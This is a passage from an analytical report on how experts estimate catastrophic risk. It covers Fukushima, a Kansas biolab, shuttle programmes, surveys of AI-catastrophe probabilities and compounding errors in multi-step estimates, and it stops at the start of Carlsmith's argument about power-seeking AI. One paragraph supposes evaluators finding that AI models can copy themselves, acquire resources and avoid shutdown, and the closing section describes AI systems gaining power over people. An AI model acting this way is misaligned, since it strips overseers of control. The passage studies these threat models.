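The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) revised its estimate of the largest tsunami that could hit Fukushima Daiichi several times before the March 2011 disaster. The ground around the four wrecked reactors was 10 metres above the sea-level baseline, and their seawater cooling pumps stood at about 4 metres.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the site |
|---|---|---|
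| 1966 | Highest water recorded at a nearby port, after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, using known past earthquakes | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | A large earthquake assumed in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2008 | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 | about 9 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | What happened | about 13 m at the shore, up to about 15 m around the buildings |

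None of the design estimates came with an uncertainty range. The civil engineers' method gave a single height that included a margin for error. The engineers varied the position and angle of each earthquake fault and took the worst result, which on average was about twice the height that past tsunamis had reached. This margin covered uncertainty about the earthquakes in the model, but it gave Fukushima little protection because the model included no large tsunami-producing earthquake in the part of the trench offshore.

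Government seismologists had filled that gap within months. In July 2002, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the trench, with about a 20% chance of one in the next 30 years. TEPCO's engineers eventually applied a model of an 1896 earthquake, which had struck farther north, to the trench off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. In the summer of 2008, managers decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

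The managers had some reason for doubt. No historical record showed such an earthquake off Fukushima, and specialists disagreed about whether one was possible there. The 869 tsunami was better documented, because geologists had found its sand deposits far inland, but the modelled wave would have swamped the pumps without reaching the reactor buildings. The 15.7-metre figure was also right partly by luck. It was calculated for an earthquake of a little over magnitude 8, but the real one was magnitude 9.0, which hardly any seismologists had expected, and released roughly ten times as much energy.

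This uncertainty was a reason to widen the estimate or add cheap protection, such as watertight doors and generators on higher ground. TEPCO instead kept basing its precautions on 6.1 metres while the higher figure was under study, which in practice gave the higher figure no weight.

Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk and argue that a single accident cannot rule out bad luck with an extremely rare event. They are right that one accident is weak evidence of how often such events happen. The earlier calculations are better evidence that the design height was too low, because they predate the accident.

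### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. In its review of plans for a new laboratory, the National Research Council noted that the United States had been free of the disease since 1929 and had kept research on the live virus off the mainland. The Department of Homeland Security planned to build the laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, in Manhattan, Kansas, in the middle of cattle country.

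In 2010 the department described the risk as "extremely low". The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* combined the department's own estimates for each escape route and found a nearly 70% chance that an escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory over its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The Council's committee thought the true risk could well be higher, partly because the department's assessment had left out the daily hosing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air.

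Congress then required a new assessment. The department's 2012 version put the 50-year risk at about 0.11%, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The earlier estimate of 70% is equivalent to about 1 in 42 a year, assuming the same risk each year, so the estimated annual risk fell by a factor of about 1,100 in two years.

A stronger building was part of the explanation. A university official told the Lawrence Journal-World that the new design met nuclear standards for structural strength, and the plans included a zone hardened against winds of up to 228 miles an hour. But the two largest contributors to the 70% risk estimated in 2010 were virus carried out on contaminated objects and in the airways of workers without respirators. KBIA (2012), a Missouri radio station, quoted the same official as saying that the 2012 risk was only 0.008% if tornadoes and earthquakes were left out. By these estimates, everyday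 operations had become about 15,000 times safer, which stronger walls cannot explain.

Most of the rest came from safeguards and the factors that the analysts assigned to them. They drew a tree for each escape route, with a branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each branch had a probability and a reduction factor for how much virus would get through. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) examined a sample of these numbers:

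- The analysts assumed that workers would always wear respirators around infected animals, and that 2.5% of the respirators would fail. This was a tenth of the roughly 25% that a study had found when masks fitted poorly. Another study they cited, of workers after Hurricane Katrina, had found a failure rate of about 75%.
- For spills and similar accidents they assumed a virus concentration that the committee considered at least 100 times too low for the most common laboratory work. They had relied on a cell-culture paper from 1966.
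- For virus in the air of animal rooms they used two studies and left out at least four that had found much higher concentrations.
- They treated filters and other equipment as either working perfectly or not at all, and so ignored partial failures that no alarm would detect.

The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) adds that the analysts treated all events as independent and assumed, for at least one way a pathogen could escape, that workers would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere. Multiplying several optimistic values can lower a risk estimate by many orders of magnitude. The committee called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects", although it considered the building's design sound.

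The committee also found that the analysts had not properly expressed their uncertainty. They had allowed for random variation but not for their own lack of knowledge. They ran the model with a low, a middle and a high amount of virus, then gave the results weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. This weighting has no basis in probability theory. If the amounts followed a lognormal curve and the high value was ten times the middle one, the method would give only about half the true average.

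Some of the errors overstated the risk. The 2012 analysts had concluded that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than ordinary operations to release the virus, but the committee thought their estimates for earthquakes and tornadoes were too high. For earthquakes, the analysts had used a slow kind of shaking that matters little for a low building, which overstated the hazard about twentyfold. They had also ignored the building's strength. Correcting only these errors would make the total risk even lower, and it would then depend almost entirely on the disputed figures for daily operations.

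The 2010 estimate may have been too high as well. Workers without respirators accounted for about half of the estimated risk, but experiments at two foot-and-mouth laboratories found that, for a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes was enough to stop people spreading the virus between animal rooms. Removing that route from the estimate entirely would still leave a 50-year risk of roughly 35% to 45%. The committee gave no estimate of its own, but the true risk seems most likely to lie between the two official figures.

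Nobody has tested either estimate. KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational* reported in August 2026 that the laboratory was not yet using its high-containment areas. The Agriculture Department, which now owns it, had found problems with the air supply and sealing rooms, and an inspection report by its inspector general, USDA OIG (2026), lists faults to fix before those areas can open. The 2012 estimate assumed that the building would work as designed, so these faults are some evidence against it, though inspectors found them before any dangerous virus arrived. Ten years of operation without a release would not show which estimate was closer, because even the 70% estimate implies a 79% chance of that.

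### Overruled experts and overconfident ones

Six months before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, warned that the rubber seals, called O-rings, could cause a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours against flying in freezing weather. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

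The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarises, found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. They had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and gradually come to regard the damage as normal. In one case hot gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius, and because a test ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the design had failed. NASA also required numerical evidence to stop a launch, and the engineers had few data on cold weather.

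So the managers were overconfident too, but their mistake is poor evidence about how well specialists judge uncertainty. The engineers' own figure of 1 in 100 and the later assessments that missed the danger from foam are better evidence. At Fukushima, TEPCO's managers chose to use the figure of 6.1 metres, while most specialists in the field failed to expect a magnitude 9 earthquake. In Kansas, the department played down its own numbers in 2010, but the analysts made the optimistic assumptions of 2012.

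A panel whose ranges are too narrow needs different members or methods, but even perfectly calibrated ranges will not help if the organisation sets its experts' estimates aside.

### An estimate that was too high, and the disasters people remember

Before the shuttle, NASA had overestimated the risks of the Apollo programme. According to Jones, a NASA risk analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%. Another estimate was that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely. Apollo crews landed on the Moon on six of seven attempts, and no astronauts died in space, although three had died in a launch-pad fire in 1967. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million.

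The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, because engineers kept improving the spacecraft, partly because the danger alarmed them. But the overestimate also did harm. NASA's administrator feared that the figures could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Jones argues that Apollo's success then convinced NASA that such calculations were too pessimistic, and that the agency designed the shuttle without them.

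People who write about overconfidence seldom collect cases like Apollo. Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun (2024) introduce expert overconfidence with the 1 in 100,000 figure for the shuttle, though they note that NASA had strong evidence against it. A hazard that turns out to be smaller than feared usually doesn't lead to an accident, an inquiry or a famous report.

This would make experts look overconfident even if they were perfectly calibrated. Suppose panels assess 10,000 facilities and give each a central estimate of one accident in 10,000 years, with an error factor of 5. If the panels are well calibrated, 5% of the facilities have a true rate above the range. If the true rates follow the usual lognormal distribution, one or two facilities will have an accident in a typical year, and about a quarter of all accidents will happen at the riskiest 5%. Someone who studied only the accidents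 would therefore find that the range had been too low in about 25% of cases, rather than 5%. With an error factor of 10, the share would be about 40%.

The remedy is to choose cases before looking at how they turned out, or at least to include every case of a given kind. Benjamin and colleagues did this only partly. They looked for programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, which favours large gaps between expected and actual risk, but for rockets they had a record of 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999, of which 390 failed. They estimated that the initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about 10 times what known problems would have suggested, and that of the American Atlas about 3 times. The Delta rocket showed almost no gap. Its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced its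 unreliable parts.

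## What do expert panels say about AI catastrophe, and whose opinions do they include?

Recent expert panels have put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%. Much of the difference comes from what each panel counted as a catastrophe and how soon it had to happen, and the rest comes from who took part. There is no record of accidents to test the estimates against, but readers can still ask, as in the Lewis review, whether the estimates cover the views that informed specialists hold.

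### The main estimates

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2023 they randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction, to see how much the wording affected the answers.

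The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, had them debate in teams and awarded prizes for good written arguments.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 participants rated 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

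The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned repeatedly since June 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the risk in a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

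| Panel | Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | None | 5% | 47% gave at least 10% |
| Same survey | 661 others | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Same survey | 655 others | The same, from any AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave at least 10% |
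| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | Nearly all from 0.1% to almost 100% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Highest answer 100 billion times the lowest above zero |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) for the highest-rated risk | Widest for catastrophic outcomes |
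| Longitudinal panel, 2026, slow scenario | AI experts (277 in an earlier wave) | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | – |
| Longitudinal panel, 2026, rapid scenario | The same | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% | – |

The older rows are out of date. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 had not seen the systems of the past three years. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods, from October 2025, still lists the results as coming soon. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, from a survey he identifies only by its date, December 2024. If those figures are right, the typical researcher had become more worried since 2023.

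A more recent poll is too small and loosely worded to settle that. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good. These percentages are shares of respondents who chose a given phrase, so they can't be compared with a median probability.

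The outcomes in the table also differ greatly in severity. In the Delphi study, a loss of just over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, while the longitudinal panel's threshold is about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting projects using the stricter threshold produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The looser definition may not be the whole explanation, though. The longitudinal panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. That is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a single kind of risk, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The comparison is rough, because the Delphi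 experts could also count harm to things like democracy and civil rights, but it suggests that the Delphi panel was more worried.

Press reports often quote individuals whose estimates are higher still. In September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quoted Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. No panel's median is close to that for an outcome that severe within a decade.

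### What the medians hide

Half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave answers between 1% and 25%. A quarter gave lower answers and a quarter gave higher ones, including some who answered 100%.

Disagreement in the tournament was far wider. Seven people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the other experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of roughly 400,000. The AI experts' answers were closer together than the superforecasters', but even without two far lower outliers, they ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, so two people who agree that extinction by then is very unlikely could mean probabilities as different as one in ten thousand and one in ten billion.

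A median can also stay the same while opinions change. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, many can change their answers before the median changes.

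The mean is often much higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper discussed below, reports a mean of 16.2% for the first question in the table, where the median is 5%.

 

Someone who trusts every respondent equally and has to base a decision on one number should use the mean, as in the earlier example of the two urns. By that reasoning, the survey's headline figure is about a third of what it should be for such a decision.

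All of this describes how much people disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. The AI Impacts surveys asked for a single probability of extinction, without a range, so the answers can't show whether individual researchers are overconfident.

The 2023 survey provides indirect evidence that many experts are unsure of their views. Of its respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

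The intervals that the studies print beside their averages show how much each average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The tournament's AI experts, for example, had a median of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. The Delphi study's interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its highest mean is of the same kind. These intervals would shrink with a bigger sample even if the experts disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn readers of this, explaining that their forecasts of AI progress had narrower intervals in 2023 only because more people had answered.

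### Who answered, and who didn't

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, to take its survey, and 15% did. Critics think the other 85% may be less worried. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argues that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

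A small difference between respondents and non-respondents could change the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. That gap of nine or ten percentage points is plausible, but lowering the median to the superforecasters' level would take a much larger one.

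People already very worried about AI are unlikely to have produced the AI Impacts result. The survey's invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median, 5%. However, uninterested people who responded could still differ from those who did not.

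Some of the bias probably lowers the risk estimates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, says that surveys of the field may over-represent people who are optimistic about its potential.

The Delphi study is more open to self-selection. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them, or 20%, completed the survey. Roughly 110 other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through the team's professional networks. Participants also rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and someone who specialises in AI-enabled weapons probably worries about them more than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and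 add that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The longitudinal panel has a broader mix of occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had therefore probably heard the same arguments in the same places. This doesn't make them wrong, since people may join the movement because they have studied the risks.

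People who attend events about existential risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people arriving at a Harvard event about the danger of AI, who were asked nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for people who work on existential risks gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

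*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. A panel of AI researchers in general will therefore include many people who have hardly studied the risk of AI catastrophe, while a panel of people who have studied it will consist largely of those who were worried enough to study it. Neither panel is a neutral sample of informed opinion, and it is more useful to see both than to pick one.

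### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters are a useful check because their qualification has nothing to do with AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most earned the title in a large forecasting tournament and the rest through high accuracy on a public forecasting site. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates than AI specialists of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates depended heavily on the date by which extinction was supposed to happen.

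| Human extinction caused by AI by | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The gap was also proportionally smaller for less extreme outcomes. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

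The two sides argued in teams for nearly three months but hardly came closer to agreeing. Some participants blamed the format, complaining that the discussion was spread over 59 questions, that many teammates barely took part, and that some answers made no sense, such as a higher probability that an event would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

The institute ran a follow-up that addresses part of this complaint. In it, 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on this one subject. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference, and they barely converged. Karger thinks that by the end they understood each other's arguments well. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not representative, but the participants' failure to close it is still informative.

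They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was a finding by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

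The groups agreed on much of what one might expect them to dispute. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. That outcome was broader than extinction, since it also included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The similar estimates still fit the table above, where the ratio shrinks at later deadlines, because a good part of the dispute is about how soon the danger comes.

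Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive do not fully explain the gap between the groups' estimates. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, but only to about 1%. Karger suspects that the groups also disagree about how fragile the world is, because people who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for others.

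There are reasonable arguments for trusting either side. Superforecasters have a record of resisting bad arguments, and human extinction would depend on wars, governments and logistics as much as on software. But their record comes from short-term questions with many precedents, and machines more capable than people have almost none. Neither group has shown that it can estimate a risk a century ahead.

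Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. In Wave 9, they put the chance of the smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050) at 70%, while experts put it at 62% and the public at 35%.

### Anchors and wording

Before they answered, participants in the 2022 tournament received a briefing that listed earlier estimates of the risk from AI: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is suspiciously close to the most common entry, 5%, which could well have acted as an anchor.

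But the superforecasters read the same list, and their median was less than a tenth of its most common entry. The list may also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest respectable answer. Measuring the list's effect would require a second group that answered without seeing it. The AI Impacts median was already 5% in 2016, before most of the current debate, which is some evidence that people aren't just repeating published polls. But 5% could also just be the number people give when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

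*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) raises a further concern by pointing to an experiment the institute ran with members of the public. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

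AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one case where this happened, and that case involved members of the public. It also argues that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. These points make it unlikely that 5% is just a badly rounded tiny number. They don't show that experts' answers would stay the same if they saw examples of rare events. Nobody has established which of the two formats produces more accurate estimates, and the lightning examples may also have anchored people's answers.

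The effect of wording within the AI Impacts survey looks smaller. One question asked about extinction from AI in general, and another asked only about extinction because humans cannot control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its median estimate was higher, at 10% against 5%. Different people answered the two questions, and 51% gave at least 10% on the narrower question, compared with 47% on the broader one. This four-point difference doubled the median because the two shares happened to fall on either side of 50%.

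Answers about timing depend far more on how the question is worded. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects also matter for catastrophe estimates, because people who expect powerful AI seventy years later will usually see less risk this century.

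In an early wave of the longitudinal panel, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been rapid. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the report after a reader objected. A single figure from Wave 9 depends on how likely the rapid scenario is, because the experts' estimate for 2100 is 2% in one scenario and 10% in the other.

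Published polls may now be influencing new estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human experts'. The paper attributes this partly to the models' training data, which include the expert polls. Combining all 241 answers tells a reader little more than combining a few would, because averaging does not remove errors that the members of a panel share.

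### A comparison with the 1975 health panel

On the evidence so far, AI panels have mostly included a wide enough range of opinion, at least judging by their full results. They have included both sceptics who answered zero and people who thought catastrophe nearly certain, whereas the Reactor Safety Study's medical advisers were unanimous. The tournament's organisers published separate medians for superforecasters, AI experts, nuclear and biological experts and general risk experts, and released the individual answers. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

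People who quote the results often leave out the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The median among superforecasters, who outnumbered the AI experts three to one, was 0.38%. A policymaker who saw only the 3% would know less about the range of opinion than a reader of the 1975 study, which gave an upper and a lower estimate.

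Expert panels can hardly include specialists who refuse to give a number. Some prominent sceptics regard any probability of AI extinction as guesswork and decline to offer one. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who turned down its survey a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did so, and two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

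## What goes wrong when a catastrophe's probability is a product of several judgments?

In most surveys, experts give the probability of an AI catastrophe as a single number. They can instead list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the estimates. Reactor engineers and the Kansas laboratory's analysts used this method. The method lets readers see where a number comes from, but small errors in the same direction at every step can compound into a very large error in the result.

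### How errors in the factors combine

Suppose an accident requires six failures. An analyst gives each failure a probability of 1 in 10 with an error factor of 2, so each 90% range runs from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. Multiplying the central estimates gives 1 in a million.

If the true value of every factor is twice the analyst's estimate, the true answer is 2⁶, or 64, times higher. That is unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because some factors will be too high and others too low. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the usual rule for the spread of a sum gives the combined error factor E of n factors that each have an error factor e:

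ln E = ln e × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)r)).

Here r is the correlation between the errors in any two factors, measured on the logarithmic scale, and the formula assumes lognormal curves.

| Correlation r | Combined error factor | 90% range for the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 in 5.5 million to 1 in 183,000 | 1.7 in a million |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1 in 11 million to 1 in 91,000 | 2.9 in a million |
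| 0.5 | 24 | 1 in 24 million to 1 in 42,000 | 6.5 in a million |
| 1 | 64 | 1 in 64 million to 1 in 16,000 | 24 in a million |

An analyst who multiplies the means of the six factors gets a mean probability of 1.7 in a million, which is right only if the errors in the factors are unrelated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the true mean is 14 times higher, even though each factor's range is the same.

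This correlation between errors in the estimates is different from a link between the failures themselves, though the two are easy to confuse. One flood may disable two pumps, and an analyst can allow for that by asking how likely the second failure is once the first has happened. Even after the analyst has done this correctly, the errors can be correlated, because someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard is often too optimistic about the next.

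The formula also shows that the range becomes too narrow when an analyst enters an uncertain factor as a fixed number. Suppose that five factors have an error factor of 2 and a sixth, which nobody understands well, has an error factor of 10. If the errors are unrelated, the combined error factor is 16. If the analyst enters the sixth factor as exactly 1 in 10, the combined error factor falls to 4.7, because the least certain part of the calculation no longer affects the width of the range. The Kansas analysts did this when they assumed a 2.5% failure rate for respirators.

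These formulas work when the probabilities being multiplied are small, but fail when one is near 1. With an error factor of 2, an 80% chance would range from 40% to an impossible 160%. A better method is to multiply and divide the odds by the error factor. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so an error factor of 2 gives odds between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, or probabilities between 67% and 89%. This range extends further below 80% than above it, as it should, because raising the 80% to certainty would increase the product by only a quarter, while lowering it could reduce the product by any factor.

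### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A range built from the factors leaves out the chance that the reasoning itself is flawed. Under the formula that Ord and colleagues use for this, the probability of a catastrophe X can't be lower than

P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where A again means that the argument is sound. They split P(A) into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Very good scientists have made errors of each kind. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.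 Mistakes in calculation are more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

The main case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and calculated from the survival of stars that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

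That calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in a million per year, the flawed-argument term would be 3 in a billion per year, which alone exceeds the calculated limit.

The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us whether such disasters were common or rare. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The flaw is good evidence that experts miss mistakes in important safety arguments, but correcting it did not change the conclusion.

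The main worry about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was black holes. Physicists made the safety case more robust by using several arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one is wrong. Established theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth and other bodies could stop. If that reasoning also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

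Ord and colleagues still thought more work was needed. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept the experiment if the expected number of deaths was below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the safety case was flawed and disaster followed would have to be under about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a low figure.

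Nobody had argued for a higher value either. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the technology dangerous. The probability of disaster if the argument fails is the formula's weak point, because it is the hardest number to estimate and the answer depends heavily on it.

One objection is that by this reasoning no action would be permissible, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their argument might be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that one should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million was right, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

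### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is by a researcher at the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. By that he meant an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. It need not involve extinction. The argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

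1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
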